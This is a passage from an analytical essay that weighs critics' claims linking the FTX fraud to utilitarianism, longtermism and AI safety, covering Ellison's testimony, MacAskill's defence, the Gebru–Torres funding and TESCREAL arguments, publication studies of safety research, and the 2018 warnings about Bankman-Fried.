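Ellison's testimony in October 2023 is the best evidence for the doctrine claim. She said that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought the usual utilitarian justifications for rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not work, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’*. She said the only moral rule that mattered to him was to maximize utility, which she explained as the greatest good for the greatest number "of people or beings" (Fortune, 2023). She told the jury that this had made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal over time", according to *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says* (Katersky, 2023).

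Torres had argued in 2022 that a doctrine could excuse a fraud. Ellison, who had helped commit the fraud at FTX, testified that a doctrine had made her "more willing" to do it. She had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, so she had a motive to blame Bankman-Fried's influence. Still, her account of his ethics fits what he had said in public, and "more willing" is a modest claim. The doctrine she described, however, is utilitarianism without fixed rules, and these reports of her answers don't mention future generations, extinction or AI.

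At the sentencing in March 2024, Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, said that his client made decisions "with math in his head" and without malice, and argued that his mistakes came from a wish to do the most good, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024). Molly White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that the prosecutor, Nick Roos, found the line troubling and said that Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the mathematics justified it.

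Judge Kaplan largely agreed with Roos. He recalled Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world if the other result made it twice as good. Blockworks' *SBF’s ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence* quotes Kaplan calling him "a man willing to flip a coin" over the survival of life and civilization on Earth. Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried had run his companies the same way, weighing the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains. He called this "the game", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

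Critics such as Morris cite these remarks as confirmation, but the remarks support only part of the claim that doctrine led to the fraud. Kaplan rejected the idea that Bankman-Fried had acted out of altruism and pointed to Bankman-Fried's political ambitions. Fortune (2024) adds that Bankman-Fried had spent over $93 million on political donations. Kaplan also said that "expected value" could just as well be called cost-benefit analysis, and DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* quotes him as saying, "He knew it was wrong". Utilitarianism gives everyone's happiness equal weight, so a man who weighs his own influence against his own risk of prison is not applying that theory, even though he is calculating.

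### The messages to Kelsey Piper and ordinary motives for fraud

A few days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried exchanged messages with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and effective altruist who knew him. Piper asked whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and he replied, "Yeah. I mean that's not *all* of it. But it's a lot". Defenders of effective altruism often cite the messages as proof that he never believed in it.

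The context makes the messages harder to interpret. According to Vice, Piper had first reminded Bankman-Fried of an earlier conversation in which he said that people should not do unethical things for good causes, because the side effects do too much harm. He then admitted that this had been public relations. He may have meant that he never cared about doing good, or that he cared about results and had only pretended to respect the rules. The second reading is close to what Ellison later told the jury.

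Vice preferred the second reading and went further, calling the messages "a doubling down of longtermism", since a good reputation would bring more money for the cause. On that view, any statement of Bankman-Fried's ideals, sincere or cynical, is evidence that longtermism drove him, so nothing he could have said would count against the theory. His word is weak evidence in any case, because Kaplan found that he had lied under oath at least three times.

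Better evidence of sincerity comes from the years before he was rich. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill recalls that Bankman-Fried's parents raised him as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, and that he was active on a utilitarian ethics forum before the two met. Bankman-Fried later gave away perhaps half of his salary as a trader. If he was faking, MacAskill said, it was "the most wild long con ever". MacAskill has an obvious interest in concluding that he wasn't fooled for ten years, but much of this conduct brought Bankman-Fried no public reward at the time.

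Sincere believers can also steal for ordinary reasons. MacAskill relies on *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes found that executives who commit fraud seldom plan it carefully. They often act almost without thinking, in companies where nobody corrects them, and their victims seem distant. Several facts about FTX fit this pattern. Alameda's lenders wanted repayment in June 2022, and it could pay them only by borrowing from FTX. One of the three lies that Kaplan identified was Bankman-Fried's denial that he had known Alameda would have to borrow from FTX to repay them. Using other people's money to cover a debt, and hoping to put it back, is one of the most common kinds of fraud. People also commit fraud without any theory about the distant future, as Bernie Madoff and the executives of Enron did.

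In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Stein call longtermism "a powerful rhetorical device" that lets billionaires present spending on their favorite projects as rigorous concern for humanity. They also think that Bankman-Fried's image as an altruist attracted investors. If they are right, longtermism helped the fraud grow by making him look trustworthy, whether or not it also gave him a reason to start it.

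### MacAskill's reply and the utilitarian case against fraud

In November 2022, MacAskill wrote that fraud abandons the principles of effective altruism and that a "clear-thinking EA" should strongly oppose the idea that ends justify means. He added that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' funds, he must have thought he was above such considerations.

The movement had published advice to that effect in 2017, when MacAskill and Benjamin Todd wrote about whether to take a harmful job in order to do good. As Vice summarizes it, they accepted that someone might become a banker and donate the excess pay, but not that a banker might commit fraud and donate the proceeds. This contradicts Torres's later summary, in which taking part in something immoral is "perfectly fine" if it raises more money for charity. However, MacAskill and Todd allowed for exceptional circumstances, for example when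 the expected benefits were about 100 times larger than the harms. Most careers would struggle to meet that threshold, but someone who counts 10^45 future lives could meet it easily. Torres's worry about very large numbers therefore applies to the exception, even though the rule forbids fraud.

MacAskill gave a fuller defense in the 2024 interview with Clearer Thinking. He had feared that the trial would reveal a spreadsheet with a title like "cost-benefit analysis of fraud". None appeared, and he came to doubt that anyone had made such a calculation. He also argued that the fraud was wrong even by utilitarian standards, because it did enormous harm. Utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have advised people to follow strong moral rules and distrust clever arguments for breaking them. Bankman-Fried knew this before he founded FTX. When someone shared an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky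 arguing that humans should not let ends justify means, he commented that the point was obvious.

Kahn had already pointed out in 2022 that part of MacAskill's case against doing harm was itself utilitarian. If stealing is wrong only because it usually turns out badly, someone who is sure it will turn out well this time has no reason not to steal. According to Ellison, that is roughly what Bankman-Fried concluded. MacAskill answers that the rule exists for exactly such people, since those who feel certain they have found an exception are usually mistaken. He adds that nobody should be certain that utilitarianism is true. Anyone who thinks theft might be wrong in itself has a reason to obey the rule whatever outcome they expect.

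This is a good answer for people who doubt their own judgment, but it does little to restrain someone who believes he is cleverer than everyone else, and MacAskill describes Bankman-Fried as arrogant and unmoved by disagreement. MacAskill also concedes that Bankman-Fried's ideals may have contributed indirectly to the fraud. Bankman-Fried may have felt that his good works entitled him to do some bad things, an effect psychologists call moral licensing, and his general attitude to risk may have led him to ignore what could go wrong.

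### The memo about buying Nauru

In July 2023 FTX's bankruptcy estate sued Bankman-Fried and several former colleagues. The complaint quoted a memo that an FTX Foundation officer had exchanged with Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel, who ran a pandemic-prevention group. The memo discussed buying Nauru, a small Pacific island state, and building a bunker there in case of an event in which "50%-99.99% of people die". According to the memo, the survivors might also set up a laboratory and "sensible regulation around human genetic enhancement", and there were probably "other things it's useful to do with a sovereign country, too".

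Journalists and critics eagerly repeated this story, which became more exaggerated as it spread. Slashdot's *FTX Lobbyist Tried to Buy Pacific Island to Create a New Superspecies* presented a proposal to buy the island as an attempt to buy it, and a proposed laboratory as a plan to create a new species. A representative of Nauru said that the country was not and had never been for sale. Gabriel Bankman-Fried's lawyer told Fortune (2023) that his client took no part in any plan to buy it.

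The memo shows that someone at the foundation entertained a grandiose and self-serving idea, and the bunker reflects a real longtermist interest in helping some people survive a catastrophe. But the quoted passages contain no offer to buy the island and don't concern how Alameda obtained customers' deposits. The complaint's much less memorable allegation that Gabriel Bankman-Fried's group received at least $35 million, mostly from accounts containing customers' money, is far more relevant to the fraud.

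### Which ideas the argument reaches

Bankman-Fried's philosophy combined at least three ideas that critics often treat as one, though a person can accept any one of them without the others.

The evidence of a link to the fraud is strongest for risk-neutral utilitarianism, especially when combined with contempt for ordinary moral rules. Bankman-Fried professed it, and Ellison testified that his version of it made her more willing to lie and steal. It may therefore have contributed to the fraud, but it cannot have been sufficient, since Torres estimates that at least 70% of effective altruists are utilitarians and very few of them have committed fraud.

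Longtermism adds a claim about whose happiness is at stake. This raises the stakes, which could make a rule-breaker bolder, and that part of Torres's warning is sound. But a utilitarian can find a reason to steal without longtermism. Bankman-Fried's first cause was the suffering of farm animals, billions of which are alive at any time, and the same reasoning would have applied to them. Longtermists can also accept firm limits on what they may do to other people, and MacAskill says they should. There is still little evidence that longtermism in particular led Bankman-Fried to take the money.

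The third idea is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This is a prediction about technology, and someone who thinks stealing is always wrong can believe it as easily as a utilitarian can. It was not Bankman-Fried's main interest in early 2022, when he told Cowen he would give his next million dollars to pandemic preparedness. Torres's argument is a reason to watch how people who fear an AI catastrophe behave, because fear of extinction can make extreme measures look reasonable. But the danger from AI itself depends on what the systems can do and whether people can control them, and the theft of FTX's deposits is not evidence about either.

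## The claim that FTX and other donors set AI safety's research agenda

Ten days after Torres's essay, another critic of longtermism, Timnit Gebru, used the FTX scandal to argue that research priorities follow funding. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems and says that Google fired her over her concerns about large language models. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, published in *Wired* on 30 November 2022, she argued that billionaires had turned AI research toward preventing a hypothetical apocalypse, while the companies they backed released products that harmed marginalized people.

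Gebru's argument is the fullest version of the funding claim. If she is right, Bankman-Fried's money would have distorted research even if he had earned it honestly, and other donors may still be distorting it.

### The essay's factual premises

Gebru was right that Bankman-Fried was among Anthropic's main early funders. In a 2023 conversation with Torres, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she went further, saying that most of the company's money came from him. By then a new funding round had cut his share below half. She also said that his cause was stopping an apocalypse, or bringing about a utopia, through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. But AI received only a small part of the Future Fund's money.

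The essay also cited $100,000 in Future Fund prizes for papers at a workshop on machine-learning safety. Such prizes are openly meant to steer research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed prize competitions, forums and close personal networks and warned of a possible intellectual monoculture. But $100,000 is about 0.3% of what the fund is thought to have committed to AI safety, and although the prizes may have prompted some papers, some entrants may have submitted work they would have done anyway.

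The donors Gebru named, who included Musk and Thiel, did put money into AI early. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a guide to later research by Gebru and Torres, lists more than $1.6 million from Thiel to MIRI, and early investments in DeepMind by Thiel, Musk and Tallinn. Their motives are less clear. Musk signed a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments and founded his own AI company, xAI, about three months later. Gebru told Torres that the two actions were consistent, because Musk warns of an apocalypse whenever he cannot control the leading company. If she is right, rivalry explains his conduct better than longtermism does.

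OpenAI was Gebru's main example of effective altruism's influence. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion when they founded it in 2015. Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, gave it $30 million in 2017, or 3% of the amount pledged. Fear of AGI helped motivate OpenAI's founders, but Kahn had cautioned two weeks before Gebru's essay that some of the AI laboratories' backers were not necessarily effective altruists.

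Gebru also objected to AI safety courses on university campuses, which she saw as recruitment. Interested students do have a path to paid work. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, recommends two programs that pair newcomers with mentors and names four grantmakers: Coefficient Giving, CAIF, SFF and the British government's AI Security Institute. The short list suggests that a few funders have a lot of influence over who can stay in the field. It is less clear how much the courses change students' minds, because those who enroll may already be worried about AI.

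### An agenda older than the Future Fund

Most of these premises are broadly true, but FTX's money came too late to set the agenda. Researchers met in Puerto Rico in January 2015 to discuss how to make AI safe and beneficial. The meeting led to a research agenda and an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes a young field that already had its own laboratories, regular workshops at the main machine-learning conferences, and the interest of philanthropies concerned with existential risk. The paper came out in May 2021, nine months before the Future Fund opened.

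This history better fits Gebru's point about older donors. Soon after the Puerto Rico meeting, Musk gave $10 million to its organizer, the Future of Life Institute, which used the money for research grants. The researchers had written their agenda before the gift, so Musk did not dictate it, but he helped ensure that these questions, and not others, received early funding.

The years after FTX failed provide another test of the claim. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences based on their titles and abstracts.

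| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |

Safety's share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, when the number of papers went from 160 to 580. By then the Future Fund had been closed for a year. The fund may have paid for some of this work, since grants take time to produce papers, but it can hardly explain the number more than doubling again in 2025. ChatGPT is a likelier cause. OpenAI released it on the day Gebru's essay appeared, and it gave researchers a powerful new kind of system to study and companies a commercial reason to pay for the work.

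### What safety researchers work on

The recent studies of AI safety measure what the field publishes. This is a partial test of whether donors steer research, because a field dominated by fear of an apocalypse should produce many papers about one. The best evidence would come from following scientists before and after a grant, or from comparing those who won money with those who narrowly missed it, but these studies do neither.

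FTX and other donors have not set the agenda for safety research at the main conferences. Silva found that 72% of safety papers were about interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about deception by AI systems, keeping control of them, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

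That percentage is probably too low for the field as a whole. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that safety researchers often publish in preprints and blog posts, which Silva did not count. Many people also study interpretability because they fear a catastrophe. Even so, most of the work is useful for systems that companies already sell, so a donor's fear of extinction is not needed to explain it.

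Silva's figures are also partly at odds with the claim that safety research displaced ethics research. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share of the total rose slightly. At the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, however, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, while safety's was 6.4%. Ethics research might also have grown faster if safety had not been competing for the same researchers.

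Silva nevertheless thinks the results support critics like Gebru, because of what safety researchers leave out. About 11% of their abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% in ethics, and none of their 2,182 abstracts names Black communities. The method partly explains the contrast, since the language models were instructed to classify most work on social bias as ethics. To get around this, Silva also checked how papers about race described the harm, whichever field they were in, and found that only 3 of 254 called it a safety problem.

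Donors' beliefs are one possible reason for this gap, and cost is another. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) estimates that a purely computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a careful study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. In Silva's sample, 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and about 1% studied people. Funders could have paid for more studies of people, so they bear some responsibility, but researchers short of money would have preferred computational work whatever their donors believed.

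### The influence of AI companies

Companies probably affect research more than donors do, because they employ many of the researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Company researchers increasingly studied how to train and test models before release. They had largely stopped publishing on bias, leaving that work to the universities.

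Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicize the harm its own products do. They infer the motive from the pattern of publications, and one of their results does not fit this explanation well. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, and medical or financial uses, but so did only 6% of papers by academics, who had nothing to sell.

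Gebru's experience is more direct evidence that money can influence research. If her account is right, she lost her job at Google because the company disliked her conclusions. But Google had a business interest in language models, which gave it a reason to object to criticism of them that had nothing to do with longtermism.

Companies also fund academic research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025), which covers AI research in general, reports that the largest technology companies funded about 10% of papers at leading conferences. The estimate counts only funding that researchers acknowledged, so the real share is probably higher.

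### The TESCREAL paper

In 2024 Gebru and Torres published a longer version of the argument in the journal *First Monday*. They named seven ideologies that they believe drive the race to build AGI, and combined the initials into TESCREAL:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism is an early, libertarian form of transhumanism that looks forward to unlimited growth in intelligence and lifespan.
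- Singularitarianism is the expectation that machines will surpass human intelligence and that change will then become too fast to understand.
- Cosmism adds the hope that humanity's descendants will spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism here means the community around the website LessWrong, which tries to teach people to reason better and considers AI one of the world's most important problems.
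- Effective altruism and longtermism complete the list.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says that the movement to build AGI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the argument that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, that the other ideologies in the bundle grew out of it or share its members, and that all of them promise a utopia while warning of an apocalypse. On this account, a company that adopts this outlook can call itself an AI safety organization while it builds unsafe products. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these beliefs.

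The paper mentions FTX only briefly, listing its $500 million investment among several that believers made in AI companies, and the fraud is not part of the paper's argument. Morris, who thinks the FTX scandal was about more than one man's crime, calls the paper "an invaluable map" of the ideologies behind the scandal. But a history of who funded AGI cannot explain why someone stole from FTX's customers.

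Globaia's guide gives amounts for five payments or pledges mentioned in the paper: Thiel's donations to MIRI, the founders' pledge to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, FTX's purchase of Anthropic shares, and Open Philanthropy's grant of $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than 99% of the total, which is about $1.54 billion. Globaia lists the last grant under xAI because the center's director advises that company, although the money went to the center.

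The paper is therefore better evidence that wealthy believers helped start AI companies than that they told safety researchers what to study. Belief also explains less about the companies' later development. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, also written by critics of the industry, says that firms such as OpenAI first used "AGI" for a machine that would rival human intelligence and later made the term central to their marketing. By 2023 Microsoft, which had an obvious commercial motive, had reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI, ten times what the founders had pledged.

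The paper also makes two points that do not depend on anyone's ideology. It argues that engineers test a product against its intended job, so they cannot properly test a system meant to do everything. It also notes that Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarize papers and solve mathematical problems, among other things, but withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce convincing nonsense.

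Claims of generality can also divert money from useful work. Lesan AI, a startup that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although studies found that the large models performed poorly in those languages. Claims about AGI did affect funding in this case, but the funders were investors looking for a profit, not donors.

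### Replies from AI safety and from people who reject the opposition

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan concedes that the label is useful to outsiders, because people in Silicon Valley who disagree about AI often share assumptions they do not notice. But Brennan argues that it is a mistake to treat everyone who holds one of the beliefs it covers as holding all of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wants to stop AI research indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it will be to blame for deaths that AI could have prevented. Gebru and Torres put both men in the same group, so no one can infer from a donor's membership in it which research that donor will support. Brennan's only comments on Bankman-Fried are that every large movement includes some people who do evil things and that effective altruists condemned the fraud.

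Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. Someone who believes AI might cause human extinction within 30 years has reason to worry about it more than climate change, even without a theory about the value of future people. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave a similar answer when an interviewer asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. In remarks quoted by Silva, he said extinction was "not something in the very distant future" and that other issues would cease to matter once everyone was dead. This reasoning would justify giving extinction priority if the risk is high and imminent, but it doesn't show that the risk is either.

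The funding claim fits poorly with two of the best-known converts to this view, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Both pioneered the methods behind modern AI and were eminent long before they began to warn about extinction. Gebru told Torres that neither had belonged to the TESCREAL movements. She traced Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Tegmark, and linked Hinton's to a former student who had co-founded OpenAI. She offered no evidence that donors' money had persuaded either of them.

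Other writers deny that AI safety and AI ethics have to compete. *How to engage with AI 4 social justice actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Gebru and like-minded researchers as natural allies who also worry about a few companies controlling a powerful technology. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, consider the fields complementary, since a system that treats people fairly also has to be reliable and under control. But their study of 6,442 papers found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. They take no side on what they call the "distraction argument", that fear of extinction draws money and attention away from present harms.

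Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar separation in 3,555 papers. More than 95% of them ignored the other field or mentioned it only in passing, and just 32 tried to discredit it. But the two fields shared many concerns, including opaque systems and weak regulation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend cooperation on shared problems and warn against assuming that every safety researcher is a committed longtermist. They doubt that the two communities can easily merge, partly because different funders support them. Kasirzadeh works at both Google DeepMind and a university, so critics of industry funding may discount this advice.

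Some problems belong to both fields. As a safety measure, companies use filters to stop their models from producing abusive language. Several papers in Silva's sample found that such filters harm speakers of African American English, but those papers were presented as work on ethics. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should include all research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and observes that safety researchers often treat some of this research as marginal. This definition would settle the dispute over the name, but funders would still have to decide how much to spend on each kind of harm.

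### Whether the warnings are true

Gebru's argument is about how researchers choose their questions, so it cannot show that their answers are wrong. A donor's interest is a reason to check a finding carefully, including when the researchers are critics of the industry. Strauss and colleagues received money from the Omidyar Network, which eBay's billionaire founder created. Their conclusions still depend on whether they classified the papers correctly.

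The same is true of technical claims about AI. Strauss and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with harm from products already in use, list reward hacking among the areas that AI companies consider most risky. Reward hacking occurs when a system exploits flaws in how its success is measured. Researchers can test whether a particular model does this, and others with different funding can repeat the test. It is much harder to establish whether such failures could grow into a catastrophe, and knowing who paid for the research does not help.

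## The claim that missing the fraud shows poor judgment about AI risk

In November 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the collapse of FTX was a reason to put less trust in the judgment of people who have studied whether AI will cause human extinction. Because nobody can settle that question by experiment, most people who want an opinion on it have to rely partly on these people's judgment.

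Cowen made the argument in only a few sentences of *A simple point about existential risk*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. Hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund foresaw the threat to the fund's own existence, although they were as close to it as anyone. Cowen was therefore skeptical that they could predict existential risks in general, which involve far more complex and distant systems. He added that many of these risks come down to hubris and human frailty, and that he would generally rather invest in talent and good institutions than try to fine-tune predictions.

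Another critic made a similar argument about MacAskill, who had advised the Future Fund. The critic asked why anyone should trust MacAskill's views on the next million years if he could not see the threat to his own reputation and movement from Bankman-Fried.

### How predicting a fraud differs from predicting a catastrophe

Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, replied with a parody, *If The Media Reported On Other Things Like It Does Effective Altruism*. In one of its invented news stories, a gunman wounds a UN climatologist whose models forecast temperatures up to 2200. The reporter asks why anyone should trust climatologists about a future catastrophe when they "can't even protect themselves in the present".

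Defenders of effective altruism said that people could miss the fraud at FTX and still be right about extinction risks. Similarly, a climate model can be right even if the person who built it knows nothing about crime. They argued that Bankman-Fried was hiding the fraud and was the person best placed to hide it, whereas anyone can study the dangers facing humanity. This contrast is weaker for AI, because companies keep much of their work secret and the most dangerous systems may not exist yet. Still, predicting AI risk and predicting fraud require different knowledge, and someone who understands machine learning may be a poor judge of a donor's accounts.

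The parody is less effective when applied to the Future Fund than to a single scientist, because the fund's staff claimed a general ability to find neglected dangers, while a climatologist claims only to know about the climate. One reader suggested a closer comparison, in which a climate organization builds its headquarters on a flood plain, buys no insurance and loses the building in a flood. Its models might still be sound, but people could reasonably trust its advice about risk a little less.

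Another reader imagined a forecaster who warns of a new pandemic. Bad forecasts of earlier pandemics would be a strong reason to ignore the warning. Elementary mistakes in a statistics paper would be a weaker reason, and a poor record at video games would hardly matter. The reader thought missing the FTX fraud was most like the mistakes in statistics. This seems about right, because the failure was embarrassing and bears on general competence but was not a failed prediction about AI or pandemics.

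Almost nobody in the movement had tried to estimate the chance of fraud at FTX, so missing it was hardly a failed prediction. Anyone could have proposed an investigation of the Future Fund's donor in its public competition for project ideas, but a defender who pointed this out knew of nobody who had. Cowen's argument could therefore be recast as a claim that people who never thought to investigate their own funder may also have overlooked some danger to humanity. Toby Ord had allowed for that possibility in *The Precipice*, where he put the risk from unforeseen man-made causes at about 1 in 30 over the next century.

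Cowen's premise also needs qualifying. MacAskill had warned publicly in May 2022 that Bankman-Fried's wealth was volatile, so the movement's leaders knew that the money might disappear. They expected that if it did, the cause would be a fall in the market.

Outsiders also missed the fraud. Benjamin Todd pointed out that in early 2022 about 40 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 1% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year. The venture capital firm Sequoia and the asset manager BlackRock had invested in FTX. According to the London Review of Books, the writer Michael Lewis first met Bankman-Fried because a friend who was considering a business deal with him wanted to know who he was. Lewis then spent long periods at FTX's headquarters and, as MacAskill told Clearer Thinking, noticed no signs of fraud. Employees close to Bankman-Fried's inner circle kept large sums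 of their own money on the exchange.

### How much a missed fraud should change one's mind

Under Bayes' rule, missing the fraud counts against a group's judgment only to the extent that a group with poor judgment would be more likely to miss it than a group with good judgment. The numbers in the example below are invented.

Suppose someone starts by thinking a group is equally likely to have good or poor judgment. Suppose also that the fraud was so well hidden that people with good judgment would miss it 90% of the time, and people with poor judgment 97% of the time. The probability that a group that missed the fraud has good judgment is then 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.97), or 48%, which is barely below the original estimate of 50%.

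The result is different if the group ignored a warning. The second row of the table shows the result for a vague warning, and the third for a clear one.

| What the group did | Chance of this with good judgment | Chance with poor judgment | Probability that its judgment is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the fraud without a warning | 90% | 97% | 48% |
| Ignored a vague or outdated warning | 60% | 75% | 44% |
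| Ignored a clear warning | 30% | 70% | 30% |

The result also depends on how confident someone was to begin with. A person who was 80% confident in the group, perhaps because of its earlier work, would still be 63% confident after learning that it had ignored a clear warning.

Judging a donor is also a different skill from judging AI risk. Suppose that people with good judgment about donors are right about AI 60% of the time, and people with poor judgment about donors 50% of the time. If missing the fraud lowers the probability that a group has good judgment about donors from 50% to 30%, the chance that the group is right about AI falls only from 55% to 53%. If the two skills were much more closely linked, with figures of 80% and 40% instead of 60% and 50%, the chance would fall from 60% to 52%.

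Cowen's argument is therefore weak against people who had no special information about Bankman-Fried, and stronger against anyone who received a clear warning.

### What Alameda's staff said about him in 2018

The main evidence about warnings comes from TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, a 2023 investigation based on documents and interviews with seven people. Bankman-Fried had founded Alameda Research with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Two donors in the effective altruism movement provided much of the firm's starting capital on generous terms.

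Within months, several early Alameda employees thought Bankman-Fried was running the firm dangerously. Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer, told TIME that Alameda had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. Bankman-Fried did not separate the firm's own capital from its trading capital. Another person said he took "dangerous and egregious shortcuts" and often concealed them.

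In April 2018 Mac Aulay and the other managers offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. In their planning document, they accused him of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, so the managers left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

The complaints resemble what later went wrong at FTX, where Bankman-Fried also mixed funds, kept poor records and misled investors. But none of the people who raised concerns told TIME that they had warned of a specific crime, and they said they could not have foreseen a fraud of this size. FTX did not yet exist when they raised their concerns, and prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019.

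*Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by a former employee who quit in 2018, describes a less sinister Bankman-Fried. The employee calls him a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings, but also recalls receiving a fair payment on leaving and says Bankman-Fried did not object when the employee advised applicants not to join. The employee concedes that Alameda's poor accounting was a reason to expect poor accounting at FTX, but was astonished by how bad it was, since FTX had passed audits and satisfied major investors.

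### Who heard the warnings

Most of the people known to have heard these complaints were philosophers, grantmakers or charity trustees. The clearest exception is Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, a technical AI safety organization. He described what he had heard in *A personal reflection on SBF*.

| Person or group | Position | What they heard | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | Philosopher | Concerns from at least three people in 2018 and 2019 | Advised the Future Fund in 2022 |
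| Nick Beckstead | Philosopher, later a grantmaker | Repeated reports of lying and of refusal to follow standard business practices | Became head of the Future Fund |
| Holden Karnofsky | Grantmaker at Open Philanthropy | Concerns about honesty and business ethics in 2018 | Did not answer TIME's questions |
| Trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Charity trustees | Allegations of unethical business practices in 2018 | Took no action |
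| Nate Soares | Head of MIRI | Secondhand accounts in 2018 and 2020 | Told a friend in 2021 that he was "a little wary" |

The entry for the trustees comes from Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022), which relied on one unnamed source. Many of TIME's sources were also anonymous, and at least some had fallen out with Bankman-Fried. Their accounts conflict with MacAskill's in places. Bouscal recalled that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he remembered the call being about something else, and that he had since contacted the person concerned, who did not think he had meant to intimidate anyone. He also said he had not heard at the time that Bankman-Fried had mistreated women at Alameda.

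However, MacAskill agrees on the point most important to Cowen's argument. He says the people who left told him that Bankman-Fried was reckless, wanted to double down instead of accepting a lower return, and had no interest in management. They did not tell him that Bankman-Fried was stealing from customers, but they gave him good reason to be careful with Bankman-Fried's money and promises.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

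MacAskill explained on Clearer Thinking why he had discounted the warnings. In 2018 the two sides were blaming each other, and he concluded that Alameda was a foolish venture that would soon fail. Instead, Alameda and FTX both prospered, and leading investors put money into FTX. People he knew who had left Alameda decided that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. Some of them traded on FTX, and one kept most of his life savings there.

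If this account is accurate, even some of the people who had given the warnings thought they looked outdated by 2022. That makes MacAskill's mistake easier to understand, and in the invented example it would put him closer to the second row of the table than the third. But Bankman-Fried's wealth was poor evidence that he had become more careful or honest, since reckless and dishonest people sometimes get rich too.

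Soares made a similar mistake and later analyzed it in unusual detail. In late 2020 a friend who had worked at Alameda told him stories that made Bankman-Fried sound ruthless and willing to break informal agreements. Soares encouraged the friend to speak publicly and offered support, but did not ask for many details. He treated the stories as evidence that Bankman-Fried had bad intentions, weighed them against signs that he meant well, and ended up unsure. He later thought that all the evidence fitted a man who was trying to do good without caring whom he hurt. When Bankman-Fried began giving large sums to charity, Soares felt reassured, although the gifts were not evidence of how Bankman-Fried had made the money.

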